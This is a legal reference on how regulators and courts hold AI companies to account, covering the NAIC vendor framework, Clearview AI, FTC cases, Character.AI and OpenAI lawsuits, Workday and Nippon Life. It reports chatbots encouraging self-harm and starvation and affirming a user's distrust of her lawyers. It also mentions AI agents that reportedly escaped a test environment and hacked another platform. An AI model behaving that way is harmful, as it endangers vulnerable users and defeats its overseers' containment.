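American insurers buy data and models from other companies to decide whom to insure and how much to charge. Each state regulates its own insurance market, and the states coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts common rules but cannot make law. An NAIC working group has been drafting a framework for suppliers since late 2025. NOLHGA (2025), an organisation of the funds that protect policyholders when life and health insurers fail, reported from an October meeting that the main goal was to give regulators access to suppliers' data and models so they can properly regulate how insurers use them.

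Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the first draft, which the group released on 9 December 2025. It was meant to apply to every line of insurance, according to the group's minutes (NAIC, 2025). Foley's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* explains that suppliers would have to register with state insurance departments and meet governance standards. Registration would help regulators reach suppliers they have never supervised. A state already has power over insurers, so it could forbid them to use unregistered suppliers, and a supplier that wanted their business would have to give the regulator access to its files.

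The plan has since shrunk. By March 2026 the group was considering industry comments that could narrow the requirements and the circumstances in which a supplier must register, according to Foley's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). The draft of 8 July 2026, the *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), covers only a first phase, which is limited to pricing and underwriting for property and casualty insurance, such as home and car policies. Models for life and health insurance would come later.

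Even a finished framework would bind nobody until states put it into their own law. Still, it is the closest of these plans to what the lending example needs, because its purpose is to check that insurers' use of bought-in models complies with insurance law, including the law on unfair trade practices. A regulator with that access could investigate why a pricing model charges one group more than another, even if the supplier is too small to threaten the financial system.

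### Clearview AI and the 2022 fine

Clearview AI is an American company that collects photographs of faces from public websites and social media. Its software turns each face into a set of numbers, so a customer can upload a picture of an unknown person, find other pictures of the same face and see where they came from. A police officer in Ohio could upload a still from a security camera and get back holiday photographs of a woman in Leeds who has never heard of the company.

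In May 2022 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million for collecting images of UK residents and issued it an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the ICO's decisions. Clearview disputed the merits and also argued that the ICO had no jurisdiction, and the tribunal considered jurisdiction first.

UK data protection law can apply to a company with no base in the UK if it offers goods or services to people there, or if it processes personal data in a way that relates to monitoring their behaviour there. Clearview did not sell to the British public, so the ICO had to rely on monitoring. The law also excludes some kinds of activity. Some of the conduct dated from before Britain had fully left the EU's legal system, so the tribunals had to consider the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as well as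 the UK version, and the EU text excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law".

The ICO lost its case against Clearview in October 2023. The tribunal found that Clearview's processing fell outside data protection law because of its customers, not its location. According to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025), the company sold only to law enforcement and national security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and to their contractors. The tribunal held that the GDPR did not cover foreign governments' policing of their own countries, or the processing that Clearview did for them. The ICO would have had power over the same database if Clearview had sold searches to shops.

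### The reversal in October 2025

The ICO appealed to the Upper Tribunal, which reversed the ruling on 6 October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held that the exclusion in the GDPR covers matters that the EU's member states kept for themselves, such as national security, and does not exempt a private company merely because its customers are foreign police forces.

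Clearview also relied on the respect that states owe one another, which generally prevents one country's courts from judging another's official acts. The tribunal rejected this argument too. Immunity protects people who exercise a state's authority as its servants or agents, 5 Essex Chambers (2025) explains, and Clearview was running a commercial business. The ruling stops a contractor from claiming its client's immunity. This matters well beyond facial recognition because governments buy a great deal of AI from private companies.

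On territory, the Upper Tribunal found that Clearview's processing related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. This is a reasonable reading. A search that brings together pictures of the woman in Leeds from several websites can reveal where she has been and with whom, and the search is possible only because Clearview has already collected and indexed those pictures.

The Upper Tribunal decided only that the ICO had the power to fine Clearview. It sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal, which must still hear Clearview's challenge to the substance of the fine, as A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO* notes. Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* was therefore wrong to describe the fine as restored. On 19 December 2025, after three and a half years in which the two sides had argued about little except whether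 the ICO was allowed to impose the fine, the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to take the jurisdiction ruling to the Court of Appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

### Having jurisdiction and collecting a fine

A final ruling that the ICO has jurisdiction over Clearview would make the £7.5 million fine lawful, but the ICO might still be unable to collect it. Once all the appeals are over, a British court can help the ICO collect the fine from money or property in the UK. Clearview is based in the United States and has few if any British customers, so there may be nothing in the UK to take. American courts have traditionally refused to collect penalties for foreign governments.

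France's data protection regulator fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis. The next year it added a €5.2 million penalty because the company had sent no proof that it had complied. The Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024 and said it would look into whether the company's directors could be personally liable. Because directors travel and own property, the threat of personal liability may have more effect than another fine on the company.

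Jurisdiction is useful even when a regulator can't collect a fine. It lets the ICO formally find Clearview's conduct illegal, which would make it hard for the company to return to the British market and risky for any British organisation to use its database. A developer that already earns money in Britain has much more to lose. xAI and the companies behind the other big chatbots have British subscribers, and X sells advertising there, so they have reason to pay a fine they dislike. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers to block it. These orders would have little effect on Clearview, whose customers are all in other countries.

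## General consumer law as a backstop

Clearview AI sells nothing to the British public, but most AI companies depend on selling to consumers. That makes them traders under general consumer law, which bans misleading or unfair treatment of customers in nearly any trade. The law applies to a chatbot company even if sector regulators don't class it as a doctor, an investment adviser or a social network.

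General consumer law covers nearly any business, commercial activity and product, so of the five questions from the start of this reference, a regulator usually has to worry only about territory and sanctions. In the United States, the main consumer regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Congress added this ban in 1938, and its wording is general enough to apply to chatbots.

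### Deception and unfairness

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. It has three elements:

1. A company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead someone acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company targets a group such as children, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's decisions about the product.

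The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when they make it, so an advertiser can break the law by making a claim it never tested.

Unfairness is a separate ground that does not require a false claim. Under the FTC Act, a practice can be unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

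Suppose the company behind the app that told a patient to stop taking a blood thinner had advertised the app's answers as "checked by doctors" when no doctor had seen them. That would be deception, because a reasonable patient would believe the claim and might choose the app because of it. If the company had promised nothing, the FTC would have to argue unfairness. A stroke is plainly a substantial injury, but the company could reply that the patient should have called a doctor first and that the app helps many other people.

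Deception law works best against a company's misleading statements about its product. A wrong answer from the product is less clearly deception by the company, especially if the company has warned users that the product can make mistakes.

Every US state has a similar statute, which its attorney general can usually enforce, but the wording varies. Kentucky forbids "unfair, false, misleading, or deceptive" practices but defines unfair as unconscionable, which is harder to prove than unfairness under the federal test. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading actions and omissions, aggressive selling and practices that fall below professional standards of care. The bans generally apply where the practice is likely to change a consumer's decision about a purchase or contract. The Australian Consumer Law bans misleading or deceptive conduct and unconscionable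 conduct across the economy.

### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold subscriptions, at one time for $36 every two months, to an online service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It offered to help customers sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website carried a glowing quotation from the Los Angeles Times, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on the newspaper's site for young people.

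According to the FTC's *Complaint*, DoNotPay had neither tested whether its legal features performed like a human lawyer nor employed lawyers to check them. Nobody had trained the technology, which included a connection to ChatGPT, on a comprehensive, current collection of American law. If a customer wanted to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked for a "short phrase" about the incident and produced a half-page letter demanding money. DoNotPay also promised that another feature would find hundreds of legal violations on a small business's website using only the owner's email address.

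The FTC could bring its case against DoNotPay without deciding whether a chatbot can practise law, because it only had to compare the company's advertisements with the evidence behind them. DoNotPay's main office was in London, but its sales to Americans gave the FTC a territorial link.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges, and the commissioners approved the final order 5-0 in January 2025, according to the FTC. The *Decision and Order* required the company to pay $193,000, roughly the price of 900 annual subscriptions at the rate above, and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not claim that its service works like a human lawyer or other professional, including a doctor or psychologist, unless it has reliable evidence, such as objective tests by qualified people. The order lasts 20 years.

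Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, between them asked for the order to also require disclaimers about errors, independent audits and limits on the data DoNotPay collects. The order, like the case, dealt with advertising, and the FTC (2025) declined to expand it, replying that it was suited to the allegations.

### May DoNotPay give legal help at all?

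The FTC's order restricts DoNotPay's claims but does not forbid the company to draft legal letters. The State Bar of California began investigating the company for unlicensed practice of law in November 2021. In January 2022 its chief executive promised the Bar to stop using the phrase "robot lawyer", and in June 2023 the Bar sent a cease-and-desist notice. The FTC described these events in its complaint but brought no charge based on them.

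Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who became chairman in January 2025, voted for the complaint but did not want his vote read as support for the Bar. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he pointed out that the FTC does not enforce state licensing laws. He also doubted that aggressively enforcing lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised a less capable one.

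Suppose a rival service tells its customers that no lawyer checks its letters and that they may contain mistakes. A tenant recovers a £900 deposit with a correct letter from the service. Nobody has misled or injured the tenant, so a consumer regulator has no reason to act, even in a US state where the service might be practising law without a licence. This won't bother people who think licences mainly protect lawyers from competition, but those who think clients need somebody accountable before anything goes wrong will see a gap that consumer law cannot fill.

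### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described the case as the first chatbot harm suit brought by a state. Pennsylvania's medical board later sued the same company over a character that claimed to be a doctor. Kentucky's case is much broader because consumer law let Coleman challenge how the company designed and marketed the whole service.

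The complaint has five counts and also names the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). The state alleges that the company marketed Character.AI as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content, self-harm material and manipulation. It also alleges that the company designed the service to attract children, with some characters based on *Paw Patrol* and *Sesame Street*, and collected children's data without parental consent. The data claim relies partly on the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act, which had been in effect for about a week when Coleman sued, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*. Kentucky wants $2,000 for each wilful violation. It also wants a court order against further misleading or unfair practices,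 according to Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026).

The claim about safety marketing is probably the strongest, since a court can compare the company's promises with the conversations. Coleman filed an unredacted complaint on 7 October with examples from 2025. In one, a chatbot told a user who felt bad about their appearance to stop eating for a week or two. In another, a chatbot encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm. But Horwitz (2026) reports in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* that it is unclear how these chats arose, and that the filing does not give every user's age. The company could argue that some users steered role-playing characters towards such replies.

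In January, Character.AI said that it prioritised safety and had gone beyond the law by ending open-ended chats for under-18s in the United States, according to Legal Reader. This change matters less to the states than a binding order would. In October, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the company had made its restrictions voluntarily and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

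Character.AI entered bankruptcy on 12 October, and on 4 November the court approved rules for bidding on its assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million and Disney's opening bid at $20 million. Disney had earlier demanded that Character.AI remove Disney's characters.

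Kentucky, like Pennsylvania's medical board, can probably keep pursuing its order, but it would have to collect any penalty alongside the other creditors. The bankruptcy does not automatically protect the founders, so the claims against them could become more valuable than those against the company. No court appears to have ruled on Kentucky's allegations as of early December 2026.

Florida has also brought consumer-protection claims, against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida's suit should be a better test than Kentucky's of whether consumer law can control a general-purpose chatbot.

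### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

The FTC began with an inquiry rather than a lawsuit. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they protect children and teenagers who use chatbots as companions. It asked how they test for harm, make money from users' engagement and inform parents about the risks.

The FTC's chatbot inquiry uses section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information for a study without suspecting any company of a breach. The FTC can use what it learns in a later case, but such studies are slow. Its study of social media and video streaming companies began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024. The FTC does not appear to have published findings from the chatbot inquiry yet.

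### Harm without a misleading claim

Suppose a companion app for adults promises nothing about safety and warns users that its characters can be upsetting. One character tells a depressed man every night that nobody would miss him, and he eventually tries to kill himself. The company made no false claim, so the FTC would have to prove unfairness. Its 1980 policy statement on unfairness treats risks to health as substantial injury but ordinarily excludes emotional distress, so the suicide attempt would count, but the weeks of misery before it might not. The company would argue that the man could have closed the app and that many people enjoy it.

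The FTC can, however, use its unfairness authority to protect people who never dealt with the company. In 2015 it did so against the operator of a website that published intimate photographs of women without their consent. Following that precedent, an unfairness claim would suit the victims of the Grok images better than a deception claim, because nobody had promised the victims anything. But the Grok app makes a picture only when a user asks for it, and the FTC has become more reluctant to hold the maker of a tool responsible for what its customers do.

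### The Rytr order and changes of political will

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that included a feature for drafting customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that offering this feature was unfair and gave others the means to deceive shoppers. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to an order that banned it from offering any service for generating reviews, and the commissioners approved the order in December 2024 over the dissents of Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

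President Trump took office the next month. In July 2025 his administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the Commission, by then reduced to Ferguson and one other member, cancelled the Rytr order, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

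The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argues that the original complaint did not describe a breach of the law. The complaint did not allege that any customer had published a false review, or that Rytr knew of one. The Commission quoted Ferguson's earlier objection that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, paper and printers.

The objection has force, because a tool that drafts reviews can help an honest customer as well as a fraudster. Unlike a printer, though, the tool can invent a customer's experience, and an order limited to invented details might have answered the criticism. Under the same statute, three commissioners saw a breach in 2024 and two saw none in 2025. Companies and their victims therefore cannot count on a broad reading of unfairness lasting beyond an election.

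Orders against false claims about AI seem less likely to be reversed. The Commission left the DoNotPay order in place and cited it in the Rytr decision as a proper use of its powers. State attorneys general can also act independently of the federal government. Kentucky's attorney general, a Republican, sued while federal regulators were loosening their approach.

### Refunds after *AMG Capital*

The FTC also lost its quickest route to refunds. For decades it had used section 13(b) of the FTC Act to ask federal courts to stop a practice and make the company repay its customers. Scott Tucker, who controlled a group of payday lenders with misleading loan terms, challenged this after a court ordered him and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) lets courts stop a practice but not order repayment.

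The FTC can still get customers' money back if a company breaks one of its specific rules. Otherwise it must first win a case within the agency, then go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that sincerely but carelessly overrated its AI pension adviser might therefore have to change its advertisements but keep its customers' fees. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5 either, and DoNotPay paid because it agreed to settle.

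### Bodies that the FTC cannot reach

The FTC Act exempts banks, federal credit unions and airlines, among others, and does not cover most non-profit organisations. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave dieting advice to people seeking help with eating disorders. The FTC probably had no power over the association because it is a non-profit, but the agency might have been able to act against the company that supplied the software.

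Authority is divided in the same way in the case of the credit union with the faulty lending model. The FTC cannot act against a federal credit union, but the model's supplier is an ordinary company. If the supplier lied about how it had tested the model, the FTC might be able to pursue it, which the NCUA cannot do. If the supplier said nothing about testing, neither agency could easily act.

### Direct fines in the UK

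Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a stronger sanction for a first breach. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide that a company broke consumer law, order it to compensate customers and fine it without first going to court, as Pinsent Masons explains. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of global turnover, whichever is higher, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The CMA's first investigations under this power, opened in November 2025, were about online pricing practices rather than AI.

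The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says businesses are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or provides it. For example, a price-comparison service whose agent recommends deals must make sure the results are accurate and tell customers how much of the market it has searched. The CMA also expects companies to test their agents, have people check them regularly and fix problems quickly.

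This means that a regulated firm, such as a bank, cannot blame its chatbot supplier for misleading a customer. It helps less with general-purpose chatbots. The CMA's examples are about companies that use AI to market products, answer queries, process refunds or find deals, not about a developer whose chatbot gives a saver the wrong ISA limit. If the developer had advertised its chatbot as a reliable source of financial information, the CMA could challenge that claim. Otherwise, the CMA would have to show that the wrong answer was itself an unlawful commercial practice, and it might struggle to link the answer to a purchase.

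### Australia's review of its consumer law

The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) examined whether general consumer law can cope with AI. It invited written submissions for four weeks in late 2024 and held two round-table meetings. It concluded that the law was "broadly capable of adapting" to AI goods and services, and did not recommend new powers for the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the national regulator.

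One reason for this confidence is that an Australian business can break the ban on misleading conduct even if it acted honestly and reasonably. Some of those consulted worried that this would punish small businesses for their chatbots' invented answers. The Treasury saw no reason to relax the ban, because companies must make sure their technology is fit for purpose. A court has also already applied the law to an algorithm. In 2022 it ordered the hotel site Trivago to pay A$44.7 million for misleading customers into thinking it found the cheapest rooms, when its algorithm favoured booking sites that paid it more.

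According to the review, the law's coverage of psychological harm is less certain. Australian law makes manufacturers liable for injuries from unsafe goods, but its definition of personal injury excludes mental harm that is not a recognised psychiatric illness. No court has applied these rules to psychological harm and no minister has ordered a recall because of it, though the Treasury thought both might be possible.

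The law is also unclear on whether some AI products are goods or services. This affects whether mandatory safety standards apply to the talking bear and to the same character on a website, because the standards cover only goods and a few related services, such as installation and repair. The Treasury suggested clarifying the definitions of "goods" and "manufacturer". It also suggested revisiting a defence for manufacturers whose goods were safe when supplied, since a company can make the bear unsafe with a later software update.

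The review's method limits how much readers can rely on its conclusion. Most of those consulted were content with the law, but a consultation collects opinions rather than testing the law against cases. The review's most detailed example is an AI vacuum cleaner that damages furniture, and readers can learn little from it about companion chatbots. The Treasury also relied on reforms that Parliament had not yet passed.

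Australia's Parliament passed a general ban on unfair trading practices on 2 July 2026, which starts on 1 July 2027. Thompson, Hick and colleagues (2026), in *Australia's new unfair trading practices regime*, explain that it targets practices that may not clearly fall under the existing bans. It covers conduct that manipulates a consumer and causes or is likely to cause detriment, financial or otherwise, according to Bright Law's *Unfair trading practices ban passed by Parliament*. A companion app that used guilt to stop a lonely user from cancelling might breach the ban even if it made no false claims.

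The review left out the parallel consumer rules for financial services. The government is still exploring how far to align them with the new ban, according to the Australian Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026). Until it aligns them, an AI adviser that manipulates a saver into an unsuitable fund may fall outside the ban that would apply to the companion app.

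## Private lawsuits

Only the FTC can enforce section 5 of the FTC Act, so people harmed by a chatbot cannot sue under it. But many state consumer statutes let customers sue, and the general law on negligence, dangerous products and discrimination applies to AI companies whether or not a regulator has power over them. People who sue, however, have to prove things that a regulator often does not have to.

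### What a claimant needs

A private claimant must have suffered some harm. Pennsylvania's medical board could sue over a character's false licence number without alleging any injury, but a user who realised it was false and logged off would have no grounds to sue.

The company must also have owed the claimant a legal duty, or a statute must give the claimant a right. Negligence law requires people and companies to take reasonable care, and product liability law makes companies pay for injuries from defective products. Some statutes add a private right of action, which lets individuals, not only the state, sue over a breach. Several new chatbot laws include one, but laws against unlicensed work don't always.

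Causation is often the hardest part to prove. Suppose the patient who stopped taking a blood thinner sues the chatbot's developer. A doctor could testify that stopping probably caused the stroke, but the patient would still have to show that the chatbot's message led them to stop. That is easy to believe if they stopped the evening they got the message, and much harder if their prescription had run out a week before.

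Finally, a court must have power over the defendant, and the defendant must be able to pay. Anyone who sues Character Technologies now has to compete with its other creditors. Some disasters might cost more than even a rich company could pay. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a share-offering document in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

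### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. He talked mostly to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In their last conversation he asked the character whether she wanted him to come home to her, and she said yes, according to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court that October. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death, a defective product and breach of Florida's consumer law.

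The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. They argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, and compared its characters to those in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). They also argued that product liability law did not apply because the app was a service.

Conway let most of the claims go ahead on 21 May 2025. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report on MTSU's website. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The free-speech group FIRE complains in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that her analysis was cursory. The criticism is fair to a point, since she left open whether the output was speech, but that also meant the company could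 have raised the defence again with better arguments.

Her ruling on the app matters more for other families. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas expressed in its conversations. A parent could therefore bring a product liability claim because the app had no effective age check, but not simply because a character expressed a bleak view of life. Many claims fall between the two, because designing a chatbot includes deciding how it will talk.

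The company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which does not bind other judges.

### Raine and the suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

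The main ruling so far is procedural. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 ChatGPT suits, including the Raine case, and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. By 1 December there were 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No ruling on OpenAI's liability had become public.

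A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss or pause it, but the dispute was about whether the state cases made the federal one unnecessary, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling is therefore little evidence of how strong the family's claim is.

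### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability, although none of the jobs were at Workday.

US discrimination statutes mainly bind employers and employment agencies, but they also cover an employer's "agent". Judge Rita Lin held in 2024 that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates for its customers. She accepted that it could be an agent, because its customers had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. A company that sells spreadsheets is not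 an agent on this reasoning just because an employer uses one to sort applicants.

The ruling lets a rejected applicant sue a supplier directly, whereas the NCUA cannot act directly against the supplier when a credit union buys a faulty lending model. The ruling would not necessarily help that credit union's rejected borrowers, because lending law has its own definition of who is responsible and does not prohibit discrimination against people for being self-employed.

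In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, Workday had told her that its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, and that notices might have to go to "hundreds of millions" of people. The approval is preliminary, and Workday can ask her to reverse it after the two sides exchange evidence.

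The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission backed Mobley against Workday's attempt to dismiss the suit, but the case has since lost federal support. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop enforcing civil rights law on the basis of "disparate impact". Disparate impact is the theory that a rule or tool can discriminate by excluding one group more often than another, even if nobody intended it. The order did not bind private claimants or change the statutes, so Mobley could continue his suit.

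On 6 March 2026, the court issued a further order on Workday's request to dismiss parts of the latest complaint. Lawyers have treated the order as important, but Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summed it up as "not much, carry on". More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life, and her lawyer told her the case could not be reopened. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted". ChatGPT said she was, according to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements to try to reopen the case. She then filed a new suit.

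Nippon Life had to respond to all this, and sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago in 2026. Nippon Life (2026) claims under Illinois law that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, abused the court process and practised law without a licence. Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law* reports that the insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

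OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. Not being a lawyer is no defence to unlicensed practice, but the claim that ChatGPT does not practise law is a serious argument, because Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to seek help with drafting. The insurer is also an unusual party to rely on a licensing law, which exists mainly to protect the client from bad advice. No ruling on OpenAI's request had become public by early December 2026.

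The other claims avoid the licensing question but have their own problems. For interference with a contract, Nippon Life will normally have to show that OpenAI knew of the settlement and meant to disrupt it. Dela Torre's uploads mentioned the settlement, but probably nobody at OpenAI read them. According to National Law Review, the abuse of process claim needs only a finding that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced worthless filings that harmed a third party. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the dispute is really about a defective product, which OpenAI promoted by saying that it could pass the bar exam. Product liability looks like a better fit, although it usually compensates injured people rather than insurers with legal bills.

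Another family has made the licensing argument in a case closer to the blood-thinner example. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing the drug that kept her alive. Her death is an obvious injury, so the parents may not need the licensing law.

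### A suit to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a San Francisco court. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The non-profits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and allows private claimants to get court orders and refunds but not damages.

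Since 2004, a private claimant under the law must have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this condition by spending money to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, but the cost of the lawsuit itself does not count, according to At the Lectern's *Justice Evans's first opinion for the court broadens UCL standing* (2023). The non-profits do not claim that a chatbot injured them, but they say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. If they can document this, they probably have the right to sue.

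Winning will be much harder. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful. One is deploying systems that hack other people's computers. The groups' best evidence is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into another company's platform. Hacking is illegal, but a court would still have to hold the developer responsible for it. No statute clearly forbids two of the other practices, developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. For these the groups may have to rely on their argument that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable threat to the health or property of a whole community.

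The judge may also hesitate to do a regulator's job. California courts can decline an unfair-competition case that would require them to make complex economic policy or supervise an industry, and a freeze on frontier AI would involve both. No court had ruled by mid-November.

### The main defences

Companies sued over a suicide or a crime usually argue that the person who acted caused the harm. Courts have often held that a suicide breaks the chain of causation because it is the dead person's own act, but they make exceptions when the defendant should have foreseen it. The argument is stronger when a user harms somebody else. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

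A related defence is that the user misused the product. OpenAI made this argument in the Raine case, noting that its terms forbid people to use ChatGPT for self-harm and require a parent's consent for under-18s. But under product liability law, companies are generally expected to plan for misuse they can foresee, and they can easily foresee that unhappy teenagers will confide in a chatbot.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, shields online companies from liability for other people's content, but not for content they are even partly responsible for creating. A chatbot's developer will therefore struggle to use it as a defence for an answer that its own model wrote, and Character Technologies did not rely on it when asking Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. The defence would be stronger if the chatbot had found and quoted a harmful web page.

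Claimants can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a service's design. Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California judge tentatively let the state pursue claims that TikTok's features are addictive, although the company had invoked Section 230. A similar claim should be easier to bring against a chatbot, which generates its own replies, than against TikTok, where users make most of the content.

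Arbitration clauses can keep a case out of court. Many AI companies' terms require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid group lawsuits. A mother told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had used its terms to send her son's case to arbitration and argued that they capped its liability at $100. These clauses are harder to enforce against children, who can often cancel contracts they made as minors, and against third parties who never agreed to the terms, such as Nippon Life and the victims of the Florida shooting.

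### The European Union's new product liability rules

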